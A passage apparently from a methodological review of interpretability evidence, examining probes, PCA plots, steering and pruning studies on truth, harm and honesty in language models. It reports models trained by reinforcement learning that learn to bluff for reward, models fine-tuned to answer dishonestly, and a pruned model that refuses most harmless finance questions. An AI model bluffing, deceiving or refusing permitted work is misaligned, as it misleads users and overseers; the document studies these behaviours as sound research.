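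The reward for answering "derivable" without a valid proof was deliberately set at 0.6. An "underivable" answer earned a reward only if its list was correct. In one setting that reward was 0.62, and the starting model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 3B, got the list right 77% of the time. An honest attempt thus earned about 0.48 on average, less than the guaranteed 0.6 for answering "derivable" without a proof. Within 60 steps of reinforcement learning, the model gave the honest answer on almost none of the held-out underivable problems.

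Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a logistic regression probe to separate derivable from underivable problems. They fitted it on hidden states at the last token of the prompt, using 70% of 800 problems and holding out the rest. The probe was most accurate at layer 27, at 99%. They then froze it and applied it to the same layer in the trained models.

Each underivable problem is a copy of a derivable one with a single element of one rule replaced. This also guards against a common confound, because both problems have the same facts, number of rules and length.

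| | Ten runs that collapsed into bluffing | Runs that ended honest |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers on underivable problems | 0–1% | At least 60% |
| Frozen probe, AUC | 0.92–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Frozen probe, accuracy at the old cutoff | 51–73% | 91–99.6% |
| Refit probe, accuracy | 97.5–98.8% | 97.5% or more |

In the collapsed models, the frozen probe still scored derivable problems higher than underivable ones in nearly all pairs, but its accuracy was sometimes no better than guessing. The mean score of the underivable problems had risen above the cutoff of zero, to between +2 and +13, while that of the derivable ones was between +22 and +27. In the runs that stayed honest, the underivable mean was between −9 and −18. The constant shift in the worked example moves both groups equally, but here the underivable problems moved closer to the derivable ones.

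Together, the scores of the frozen and refit probes show that the distinction survived training largely along its old direction, while the position of the underivable problems on that direction changed along with the model's answers. Readers could have concluded that training had destroyed the distinction if they had seen only the frozen probe's accuracy, or that nothing had changed if they had seen only the refit probe's.

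The runs that stayed honest are good controls because they started from the same model and used the same kind of problems and the same training method, but the honest answer had the higher payoff. The large movement across the cutoff therefore can't be a general effect of reinforcement learning on these problems. A comparison also needs more than one seed. In this study, two runs at the same payoff, just below the predicted threshold for bluffing, differed only in their seed but ended 76% and 35% honest.

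On problems that needed longer proofs, the starting probe was only 90% accurate, and its AUC in six collapsed runs was between 0.90 and 0.95. All the probe results come from one 3-billion-parameter model family, a synthetic task and a single token position. The results make it hard to argue that these models bluffed because they could no longer tell the problems apart, but showing that the movement along the probe's direction caused the bluffing would take an intervention.

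### Traces of training in models that behave alike

In the bluffing models, behaviour changed but the old distinction remained. Hidden states can also differ between models that behave almost the same way. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen1.5 models of three sizes in two ways. They gave some models only safety training, on 1,000 prompts with safe replies. They first trained the others on harmful replies to the same prompts, then gave them the same safety training. Afterwards, every group complied with fewer than 0.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test, averaged over three runs.

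The team converted each hidden state from an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words that the state favours, rather than using a linear probe. A judge model then counted how many of the top 20 words name a harmful goal or a means to it. The team averaged these counts over four positions in the reply and over the middle and later layers.

Models that had gone through the harmful phase had more such words at all three sizes, by about 0.07, 0.11 and 0.07 per list, or at most one extra word in every nine or ten lists. The difference was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and type of harm and negative in the other three. When the team later trained both kinds of model on harmful examples, those that had already gone through the harmful phase generally became unsafe faster at first.

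The size of the measured difference depends heavily on how the researchers convert hidden states into words. By default, they fitted a separate conversion for each model, much like a refit probe. In a check on one run per model size, this gave differences of 0.10 to 0.12. When they instead fitted one conversion on the original model and used it for both, much like a frozen probe, the differences rose to 0.14 to 0.30. A simpler conversion lowered them to between −0.01 and 0.05, and the difference disappeared at the smallest model size.

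The comparison also doesn't control for the amount of training. Models on the second path went through an additional round, so some of the difference may come from the extra training and not from its harmful content. A third path, with harmless but unrelated replies in the first phase, would separate the two. The team also read each model's hidden states while that model produced its own reply. Two safe refusals can differ in wording, and the word lists may partly reflect that.

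Even with these reservations, the study is a warning to anyone comparing plots of an aligned model and its predecessor. The hidden states may carry traces of any earlier stage of training, including stages that the paper doesn't mention and that behavioural tests wouldn't reveal.

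## Testing whether the model uses what the plot shows

To find out whether movement along the probe's direction caused Bottman and Oblomkov's models to bluff, researchers would have to shift the hidden states along that direction while the models run and check whether the answers change accordingly.

### Three ways to change a hidden state

Suppose $v$ is a truth direction, written as a vector of length 1. Hidden states of true statements lie near +2 along it, and those of false statements near −2. The simplest intervention adds the direction at some strength $\alpha$:

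$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

With $\alpha=4$, a typical false statement moves to +2, where the true ones are. Removing the direction instead puts every statement at 0, so that nothing along $v$ distinguishes true from false:

$$h' = h-(v^{\top}h)\,v$$

If the true statements had been at 11 and the false ones at 7, then 0 would be far outside the model's normal range, and moving every state to the average of 9 would disrupt the model less.

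To copy a state, researchers run the model on a true statement A, save the hidden state at one layer and token, and put it in the same place during a run on a false statement B. They can replace the whole state or only its position along $v$:

$$h_B' = h_B+(v^{\top}h_A-v^{\top}h_B)\,v$$

B then has A's exact value along $v$ and keeps everything else.

| Intervention | What goes in | What researchers measure | What a positive result means | What a null result may mean |
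|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | False statements | Whether the model now calls them true | The direction can change the answer | Wrong direction, layer or strength |
| Remove | True and false statements | Whether the model still tells them apart | The model needs the direction, or the removal damaged something else | The model doesn't need it, or has the information elsewhere |
| Copy | A false statement and a matching true one | Whether the answer switches | The copied part carries something that can determine the answer | The information is at another layer or token, or in several places |

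A common scale makes the results comparable. Let $D$ be the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements,

$$\text{effect}=\frac{D_{\text{false, changed}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}$$

If $D$ is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding the direction raises the false ones to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model treats false statements just as it treats true ones.

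### What to compare the effect with

A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. Researchers therefore try several strengths and check at each one that the text is still fluent and that the model can still do unrelated tasks. A model that has lost the ability to do arithmetic may misjudge statements for reasons unrelated to truth. Researchers also need to test the direction on held-out prompts, because it may work only on the statements used to find it.

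Changing the answer words also helps. If the prompt tells the model to write "B" for true and "A" for false, a direction that represents truth should favour "B", while one that only promotes the word "TRUE" should not. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports such a test on vectors that make a model perform a particular task. The unaltered models followed the new labels, but the vectors' effect did not change to match them.

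The standard control is a set of random vectors of the same length as the real one. In thousands of dimensions, these are almost perpendicular to the real vector, so it can fairly easily have a larger effect than they do. In the same study, a vector added to a Qwen model had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random vector. But the effect was not specific to that vector, because three others constructed for comparison had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. In a Llama model, the real vector had an effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09.

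Vectors of equal length can also disrupt a model to very different degrees. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore adjusts the strength of each vector until all of them change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. At low strengths, doubling the strength roughly quadruples this change.

One study tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B stick to the truth instead of agreeing with the user. Adding it had a larger effect than adding any of 320 random directions, and adding its opposite reversed the effect. A stricter control used the same pairs of examples from which the direction was computed. For each pair, the team randomly chose which example to subtract from the other, then averaged the differences. Four of 320 directions made this way had a larger effect than the real one, and the result missed the threshold the team had set in advance.

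However, all four had a cosine of at least 0.80 with the real direction. If the pairs differ mainly along one common axis, averaging them with random signs still gives a direction along that axis, pointing one way or the other, however many pairs are used. The random directions were too easy to beat, and the coin-toss directions included near copies of the real one. Luo and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the cosines along with the result.

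Passing several controls does not prove that a model normally uses a direction. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), difference-of-means directions had an average effect of 0.124 on held-out data, while controls matched for length or side effects, or made with shuffled labels, had effects near zero. The paper concludes that the effect is specific to the direction, but does not claim that the direction is the only way the model represents the behaviour.

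### From plot to intervention in *The Geometry of Truth*

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama 2 models with a PCA plot, then a transfer test, and then an intervention. To choose which hidden states to plot, they first asked the model whether the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. Then they copied in hidden states, one at a time, from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago".

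Three groups of states changed the answer. One lay over the city's name and another over the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The third lay over the end of the statement and its full stop, which suggested that these states summarised the whole statement. They used this third group for everything that followed, so their reason for choosing the layer and token didn't depend on how the plots looked.

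True and false statements separated clearly in the PCA plots for the two larger models. Marks and Tegmark had written datasets in which little except truth varied, so truth was likely to be among the top components. When they plotted hidden states at the last word instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes showed which word it was. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a separate cluster.

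The plots also showed a difference between models that the researchers might not have thought to test for. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction for both. This suggested that the smaller model's axis might reflect something other than truth that accompanies it in one dataset and accompanies falsehood in another.

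In the transfer tests, truth probes fitted on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on Spanish–English translations in both larger models. Probes fitted to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets, including ones where true statements tend to be improbable. For example, "France" is the most likely next word after "Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false. The truth probes therefore weren't just detecting plausible text.

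In the intervention, they added directions found on one dataset to the hidden states of false translations and subtracted them from the hidden states of true ones. The table gives the effects on a scale from 0 to 1. Du and colleagues later used the same scale to test whether directions transfer from base to post-trained models.

| Direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
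|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| "Larger than", difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller", difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The intervention gave evidence that the model uses what the plot shows, but it also showed that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to its influence on the model. The two methods classified translations about equally well, but in the smaller model, interventions using the difference of means were several times as effective as those using the other method. Adding "smaller than" statements to the data made probes more accurate on translations but weakened interventions in the smaller model.

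The last row is a problem for the content claim because a direction for likely text changed many answers, even though it classifies truth poorly in general. The researchers suggest this happened because true translations are nearly always the probable ones, with a correlation of 0.95. So a successful intervention doesn't show which concept the direction represents. The researchers also acknowledge that their simple statements can't distinguish truth from common belief.

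### What later work found about truth directions

The gap between reading a direction and steering with it has held up. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}(\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_0)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the groups and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives something close to linear discriminant analysis, and a very large one gives the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the direction that steered best at equal side effects was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was.

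The earlier example with topic and honesty helps explain why. The best probe in that example subtracted the second coordinate (topic) from the first (honesty plus topic). Adding the probe's direction to a hidden state raises the first coordinate and lowers the second, so the model may also behave as if the text were about something else. Adding the difference of means changes only the first coordinate.

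Other work supports parts of the original account. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) used difference-of-means directions to switch almost all true/false answers in most models it tested, though not in Qwen. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why a model might learn such a direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, telling them from false ones helps to predict the next words. Their very small transformer first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions.

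Truth directions are less universal than the first plots suggested. Poulis and colleagues found that, in early and middle layers, instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct makes the truth direction for factual recall almost perpendicular to the direction found without instructions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent directions only in more capable models and left open whether the models use them. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction worked well as a probe but made answers slightly worse.

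The size of the gap between two groups of points is also a poor guide to how much the difference influences the model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the distance between the hidden states of positive and negative examples with how well steering worked for 50 behaviours, and found no meaningful relationship. If two groups move apart after training, that alone is no reason to expect the model to rely more on the difference between them.

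### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers who search for a direction that changes the answer may find one that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a tiny network. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals $x$.

Suppose the input is 1 and the researchers copy from a run with the input 5. If they copy only the third number, they get (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected, since the third number carries the signal. But if they copy along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, they get (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0 in normal runs. Because the first number differs between the two runs, copying along this direction changes the second number,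 a dormant pathway that then affects the output.

The team found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, the model fills in "Mary" as the recipient. The researchers looked in two places for a direction that carries the order of the names. The first was the 3,072 numbers inside one feed-forward component. A matrix then reduces these to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that space can't affect anything later. The second was the hidden state after the same layer. The table shows how much copying reduced the model's preference for the right name, where more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

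| What the researchers copied | Inside the feed-forward component | In the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

A part of the hidden state is "disconnected" if the three attention units most responsible for the task can't read it. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the hidden state is genuine and the one in the feed-forward component is an illusion.

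In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented the search method, object to the word "illusion". They apply the test in the table's second row to the tiny network. The genuine direction, the third number, also has a disconnected part. When that part is removed, copying gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect. By the same arithmetic, the suspicious direction keeps 40%, so it scores better on the test than the genuine one. If the remaining part is first stretched back to length 1, both directions recover their full effect and the test doesn't distinguish them.

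They also point out that the feed-forward direction switched only about 4% of GPT-2's answers, while the direction in the hidden state switched roughly 70%. They take the 4% to mean that the search found nothing, so there is no illusion to explain. They criticize a second experiment as well, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may simply produce the answer it was fitted to produce.

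The reply successfully challenges the test but doesn't refute the warning. Neither team disputes the algebra, so an expected change in the answer doesn't establish that the model normally gets its answer that way. The best evidence for the warning is that Makelov and colleagues could still find a direction, with an even stronger effect, after replacing the feed-forward weights with random ones, which have learned nothing about the order of names.

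This is fairly reassuring for alignment plots. They show hidden states between layers, where both teams found directions that work, and a difference of means is less prone to the problem because it isn't chosen for its effect on the answers. But an intervention can still produce a hidden state that the model would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common kinds of intervention, including changes along a difference of means, moved hidden states away from their natural distribution. This deviation is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it makes the result misleading if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive.

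Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of this later paper, which treats the dormant directions as a case of such deviation. The paper uses PCA plots to compare natural and altered states, which is a good use of them. If the altered states form a separate cloud, something is wrong with the intervention, but overlapping clouds wouldn't prove that nothing is wrong.

### Why a null result is ambiguous

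Suppose the washing machine model declines to answer if its evidence that the page has no answer adds up to more than 1. Two pathways each supply 2. If the engineers erase either pathway alone, the total falls from 4 to 2 and the model still declines. Engineers who tested only one pathway at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the model would stop declining if they erased both.

Makelov and colleagues also cite evidence that some components act as backups, doing little in normal runs and taking over when researchers disable another component. Even without such backups, erasing a direction from the last token's hidden state at layer 20 leaves the manual page's tokens unchanged, and attention in layer 21 can copy the information from them again.

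The engineers can make a null result more informative by erasing the direction at all tokens and all later layers, then refitting a probe to check whether the information is gone. If the new probe still separates the pages, unchanged replies are weak evidence about whether the model uses the distinction. The engineers should also show that their procedure changes replies in a case where it ought to. But wider erasure damages the model more, so a positive result needs stricter checks of fluency and performance on unrelated tasks. These difficulties also bear on the steering test on fine-tuned dishonesty in the next section, which was inconclusive.

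### Pruning weights before and after alignment training

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervene on weights instead of hidden states. They estimate how much each weight contributes to harmful replies, exclude the weights that matter most for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-ranked remaining weights to zero. In their main experiments, they zero at most about 0.001% of the model's weights.

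If a model uses the same weights for harmful replies as for everything else, pruning can't remove the harmful replies without damaging its other abilities. The team therefore looked for the largest reduction in a harmfulness score they could get while lowering accuracy on a trivia test by no more than five percentage points. They used a milder and a stricter test of harmfulness, both of which weakened refusals, so that they would measure more than the models' tendency to refuse.

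In the milder test, the reduction was 47.5% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 92.2% for the aligned version. The base and aligned versions of Qwen2.5 hardly differed, with reductions of 93.5% and 96.3% at 14 billion parameters and 93.4% and 94.0% at 32 billion. The researchers suspect that Qwen's base models had already been trained on alignment data, since they often refused harmful requests. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

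Olmo 3 7B allows a comparison stage by stage:

| Stage of training | Reduction, milder test | Reduction, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 37.1% | – |
| Further pretraining | 46.4% | – |
| Training on long texts | 70.4% | – |
| Imitating worked examples | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Learning from preferred answers | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

More than half of the rise in the milder test came before post-training began. The percentages also have different starting points. The base model's harmfulness score fell from 0.70 by 0.26, and the score after preference training fell from 0.28 by 0.27, which is practically the same amount. In the stricter test, the starting scores were all between 0.60 and 0.64, so the jump from 38.5% to 83.1% is the better evidence that something changed during preference training. (All these figures are the best from a range of pruning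 settings, scored on the prompts used to choose the settings, so they are probably somewhat too high.)

The controls give strong evidence about which weights matter. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had practically no effect, and removing the next-ranked weights had a weaker effect than removing the top ones. Targeting trivia knowledge instead also reduced harmful replies, so the method can't separate every ability from the rest. It didn't separate harmful replies perfectly either, since the pruned Llama model declined 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%.

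Orgad and colleagues claim that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful replies, not that they are sufficient. They also consider their comparisons strong evidence that alignment training causes the reorganisation, but acknowledge that only a controlled training study could separate its effect from that of more training in general. This caveat is safer to rely on than the causal claim. A useful control would give the same model equally long preference training on harmless subjects.

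Even so, this is much better evidence of use than a plot. A before-and-after plot of harmful and harmless requests shows how the hidden states differ, but it can't show which weights the model needs to write a harmful reply. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, so a plot coloured by harmfulness might look much the same before and after pruning. Reblitz-Richardson's probe for moral content was also perfect at every Olmo 3 checkpoint, so it didn't show the change that pruning found. But the pruning study can't support a claim that training changed how the model represents harm, because it measured what the models wrote, not what their hidden states distinguish.

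## Published plots on honesty, harm and grounding, examined one by one

Zolfaghari's study of fine-tuned dishonesty combines a PCA plot with probes, control models, reworded questions and a steering test, and openly states what they leave unsettled. The main problem is that each colour in the plot stands for a single model, and none of these tests removes it.

### Honesty: one model for each colour

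The study covers five starting models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Zolfaghari made an honest and a dishonest copy of each by adding a LoRA adapter, a set of extra weights trained on right answers for the honest copy and wrong answers for the dishonest one. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Zolfaghari then used probes to tell the two copies' hidden states apart. The table gives the probes' AUCs.

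| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | Honest and dishonest copies | Two control copies, layer 1 | Copies on exam questions | Copies on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B, three seeds | 0.72–0.75 | 1.000 | 0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.55–0.57 |
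| Pythia-1.4B | 0.73 | 0.9997 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.54–0.56 |

The PCA figure shows Gemma-2-9B at layer 3 and Qwen2.5-7B at layer 2, the layers where the probes did best. Zolfaghari reports each axis's share of the variance and uses the figure only to illustrate a contrast in shape. Qwen's points lie almost on a line, while Gemma's spread across the plane. A measure of the effective number of dimensions shows the same contrast, falling to about 1.06 in Llama and Qwen but never below 60 in the Gemma models.

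That line may have little to do with honesty. Because the study averages over all tokens, a massive activation at the first token could spread the points by text length. In Llama, the effective number of dimensions fell from 389 before the first layer to 1.06 at layer 2, the same layer where Sun and colleagues saw extreme values appear in an older Llama model. In one layer that Zolfaghari examined, 1% of the coordinates held 99.9% of the squared length. Both observations fit a massive activation. Leaving out the first token would be a quick way to check. Until someone does that, the contrast between Qwen and Gemma is poor evidence that they store honesty differently.

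A more serious problem with the probe scores is that every state labelled "honest" comes from one set of weights and every state labelled "dishonest" from another, so any trace that fine-tuning leaves in a model predicts the label. Zolfaghari's checks make luck, answer length and repeated questions unlikely explanations. Probes scored 0.50 on shuffled labels and between 0.49 and 0.52 when given only the answer's length, and keeping each question on one side of the split lowered the AUC by at most 0.02. But these checks can't rule out model identity, because it matches the label in every split.

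Before fine-tuning, the probes separate the two groups of texts with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.84. The same weights process both groups, so this separation must come from the texts, presumably because one group contains right answers and the other wrong ones. After fine-tuning, the groups also differ in which model processed them. The AUC rose by 0.16 to 0.28, but two control copies fine-tuned on unrelated data are just as easy to tell apart. Zolfaghari likewise warns that the rise doesn't prove that fine-tuning strengthened a representation of honesty.

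Averaging over tokens makes such traces especially easy to find. Suppose fine-tuning shifts each of 4,096 independent coordinates by only 0.02 standard deviations at every token. The two models then differ along the direction of the shift by $0.02\sqrt{4096} = 1.28$ standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.82. Averaging over 25 tokens leaves the shift unchanged but divides independent noise by 5, so the gap becomes 6.4 standard deviations and the AUC is practically 1. Real tokens and coordinates aren't independent, but averaging still preserves a constant shift better than anything that varies from word to word.

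The early layers at which separation appears also suggest that it reflects model identity. The AUC reached 1.000 at layer 1 in Llama, layer 2 in Qwen and the smaller Gemma, and layer 3 in the larger Gemma. It would be surprising if a single layer were enough to determine whether an answer about a common misconception is correct, but a change in that layer's own weights can show up immediately in its output.

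### Why a low cosine does not clear the confound

Zolfaghari deserves credit for looking for the fine-tuning trace and calls it a substantive limitation. Zolfaghari still argues that the trace is largely separate from the honesty signal, because the direction between the two control copies has a very low cosine with the direction between the honest and dishonest copies. But the cosine would be low even if the "honesty" direction were only a fine-tuning trace.

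Suppose fine-tuning shifts the average hidden state by $g+r$, where $g$ is the same for every fine-tuned copy and $r$ is peculiar to one copy. Write $H$ and $D$ for the honest and dishonest copies, and $A$ and $B$ for the controls. The two directions are

$$(g+r_H)-(g+r_D)=r_H-r_D$$

$$(g+r_A)-(g+r_B)=r_A-r_B$$

The common part cancels in both differences. If the four remaining vectors are unrelated, the two differences are unrelated too, and in thousands of dimensions that makes them nearly perpendicular. The average absolute cosine between random directions in $d$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$.

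| Model | Numbers per hidden state | Average cosine in the study | Average for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.034 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.048 | 0.017 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

Pythia's value is about what two random directions would give. The others are roughly three times as high, but that isn't clear evidence of a connection either, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and unrelated differences between models will tend to share those directions. A better baseline would be the cosine between $r_A-r_B$ and $r_C-r_E$ for four control copies, which would measure how much two pure fine-tuning traces overlap in the same model.

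The low cosines count against the explanation that a single direction separates every pair of fine-tuned models, but not against the broader explanation that each pair differs along some direction of its own.

Zolfaghari also deleted the control direction from the hidden states and rescored the honesty probe. Its log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, rose by between 4% and 23%, and Zolfaghari concludes that the two signals overlap a little. This test can't settle the matter, for the same reason as before: deleting $r_A-r_B$ leaves a perpendicular $r_H-r_D$ unchanged.

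### A puzzle in the reworded questions

Zolfaghari infers from the low scores on reworded questions that the direction depends heavily on the surface wording of the training questions. That is hard to reconcile with the high scores on exam questions from seven subjects, which share much less wording with TruthfulQA than the reworded questions do.

The amount of rewording also made little difference. Zolfaghari replaced single words with synonyms, restructured whole sentences, and translated questions into another language and back. In each model, the AUCs for the three methods were within 0.02 of one another. If wording were the problem, replacing a single word should do less harm than restructuring the sentence.

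The paper's list of limitations suggests another explanation. Because the original computing environment was lost, the rewording and steering tests used adapters whose settings may differ from those in the main experiment. The probe may have learned to recognise two particular adapters, which would explain why, in the table, it works on text those adapters processed, including exam questions, but fails on new adapters whatever the wording.

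This is a conjecture, since it isn't clear whether Zolfaghari refitted the probe on the new adapters. Running the original wording of the same 106 questions through those adapters would test it. If the AUC is close to 1, rewording caused the drop. If it is also close to 0.5, the probe probably never detected anything that dishonest models have in common.

### A steering test that raised errors in both directions

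For the steering test, Zolfaghari added the dishonesty direction to the honest copy's hidden states and also subtracted it, at one and two times the typical length of a hidden state. Zolfaghari then counted how many of 60 answers were more like a wrong reference answer than a right one.

A real dishonesty direction should raise the error rate when added and lower it when subtracted. In Llama, adding the tested direction at the lower strength raised the error rate from 53% to 80%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 78%. In the other models, adding and subtracting it at the highest strength gave rates within 5 percentage points of each other, and each rate had a standard error of about 6.5 points. Zolfaghari read some of the altered answers and found that many had broken down into repeated words, which makes their scores meaningless.

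Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion and suggests smaller steps and a check for fluency. The unaltered honest copies also gave answers that counted as wrong 43% to 53% of the time, so either the scoring is crude or fine-tuning did little to make these copies honest. In four of the five models, the push came at layers 1 to 3 because the probes scored highest there. If those scores reflect model identity, there is no reason to expect the direction to affect honesty.

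The study therefore shows that pairs of models differ and that the difference carries over to exam questions. Fine-tuning caused the difference, but any fine-tuning probably would have. The study does not settle the content claim or the use claim. Zolfaghari similarly concludes that a near-perfect AUC is not enough to show that a probe has found a meaningful direction.

### A design that could separate honesty from model identity

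To find out whether dishonest models have anything in common, researchers need several models in each condition, and they need to test the probe on models it has never seen:

1. Fine-tune eight honest and eight dishonest copies of the same starting model, each with its own seed and its own sample of questions.
2. Give all sixteen copies exactly the same new texts, so that the hidden states differ only because the models do.
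3. Fit a probe on seven copies of each kind and test it on the remaining two. Repeat this until every copy has been held out.
4. Shuffle the labels between whole models, not between texts, to find out how well the probe would do by chance.

In the last step, thousands of texts can't make up for a lack of models. With one honest and one dishonest model, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 0.5. With three of each, there are 20 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. With four of each, there are 70 ways, and the smallest is 0.014. With eight of each, there are 12,870 ways.

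A small version would need no new training. Zolfaghari already has three honest and three dishonest copies of Gemma-2-2B, made with different seeds, but reports each pair separately. Fitting a probe on two pairs and testing it on the third would be informative even with so few models. Failure would be strong evidence that the probe picks up differences between individual copies, while success would be weaker evidence that it detects honesty, because copies trained on the same answers may share a trace of those answers.

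Even sixteen models trained on different data would not fully settle the content claim. Copies trained on TruthfulQA's wrong answers might all have learned to repeat popular misconceptions, which is not the same as dishonesty. The held-out models should therefore include some trained on a different kind of wrong answer, such as incorrect sums. Models fine-tuned to write fiction would be a useful control, since they produce false statements without being dishonest.

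### Harm: an easy comparison and a hard one

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, argue that chat models refuse harmful requests by recognising superficial patterns rather than by reasoning about harm. Their evidence includes t-SNE plots of the last-token output of an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention component. In these plots, harmful and benign prompts separate clearly at every layer, while correct and incorrect answers to commonsense questions are much harder to tell apart.

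The team picked the head at random and showed all layers, which protects these plots against cherry-picking. The plots also agree with linear probes on every head. The probes reached nearly 100% accuracy for harm at all layers. For the commonsense questions, they stayed near 50% through the first 11 layers and rose to just over 60% later.

Hu and colleagues conclude that recognising harm is easier than the commonsense task, but the comparison is unfair because they matched the two groups of prompts closely for the commonsense task and hardly at all for the harm task. In the commonsense task, both groups consisted of a question followed by "The answer to this question is" and an answer, and the only systematic difference was whether the answer was right. In the harm task, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and BeaverTails, and the benign ones came from Natural Questions, a collection of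 real search queries. An instruction to write something dangerous differs from a search query in length, grammar and style as well as harm.

*False Sense of Security* found that similar probes detected format and vocabulary more than harm. The same may be true here, because accuracy is nearly perfect in the earliest layers, before the model can have worked out much about a request's meaning. This accuracy also fits the team's view that refusals rest on superficial patterns, but the patterns might be features of the datasets rather than of how the model decides to refuse. Testing harmless requests written in the style of AdvBench would help to distinguish these two explanations.

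Besides plotting and probing, Hu and colleagues disabled the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers whose probes best distinguished correct from incorrect answers. They then measured how well the models answered commonsense questions and how often a separate judge model rated their replies to harmful and benign prompts as safe.

| Model | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after | Safe replies, before | Safe replies, after |
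|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.4% | 23.8% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.7% | 33.4% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3% | 32.8% | 97.0% | 98.2% |

This is decent evidence that models can lose a good deal of commonsense ability and still avoid unsafe replies to plainly harmful prompts. It is less clear that the team removed the heads responsible for reasoning. The probes' accuracy in those layers was close to chance, so the ranking may be largely luck. With 300 test examples per probe, chance-level accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, and the best tenth of a few hundred such probes would average about 55%. The team doesn't report disabling the same number of randomly chosen early heads, which would show whether these particular ones mattered.

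The safety measure also cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from a damaged one that writes nonsense or refuses everything, because both produce safe replies. Scores were already near 100% before the intervention, so the measure could not detect an improvement and was unlikely to detect a change in how the model reaches a refusal.

The plots are evidence of a difference between two collections of prompts in existing chat models. They aren't evidence that training changed a model, because they don't compare one before and after training, and the intervention didn't act on the difference they show. Hu and colleagues have much more direct evidence for their own training method, and it doesn't depend on the plots. They tested Llama 3.1 8B against 20 kinds of rephrasing and attack, and the average rate of harmful replies fell from 39.0% in the base model to 0.8% after training.

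### Two stages that come from the same prompt

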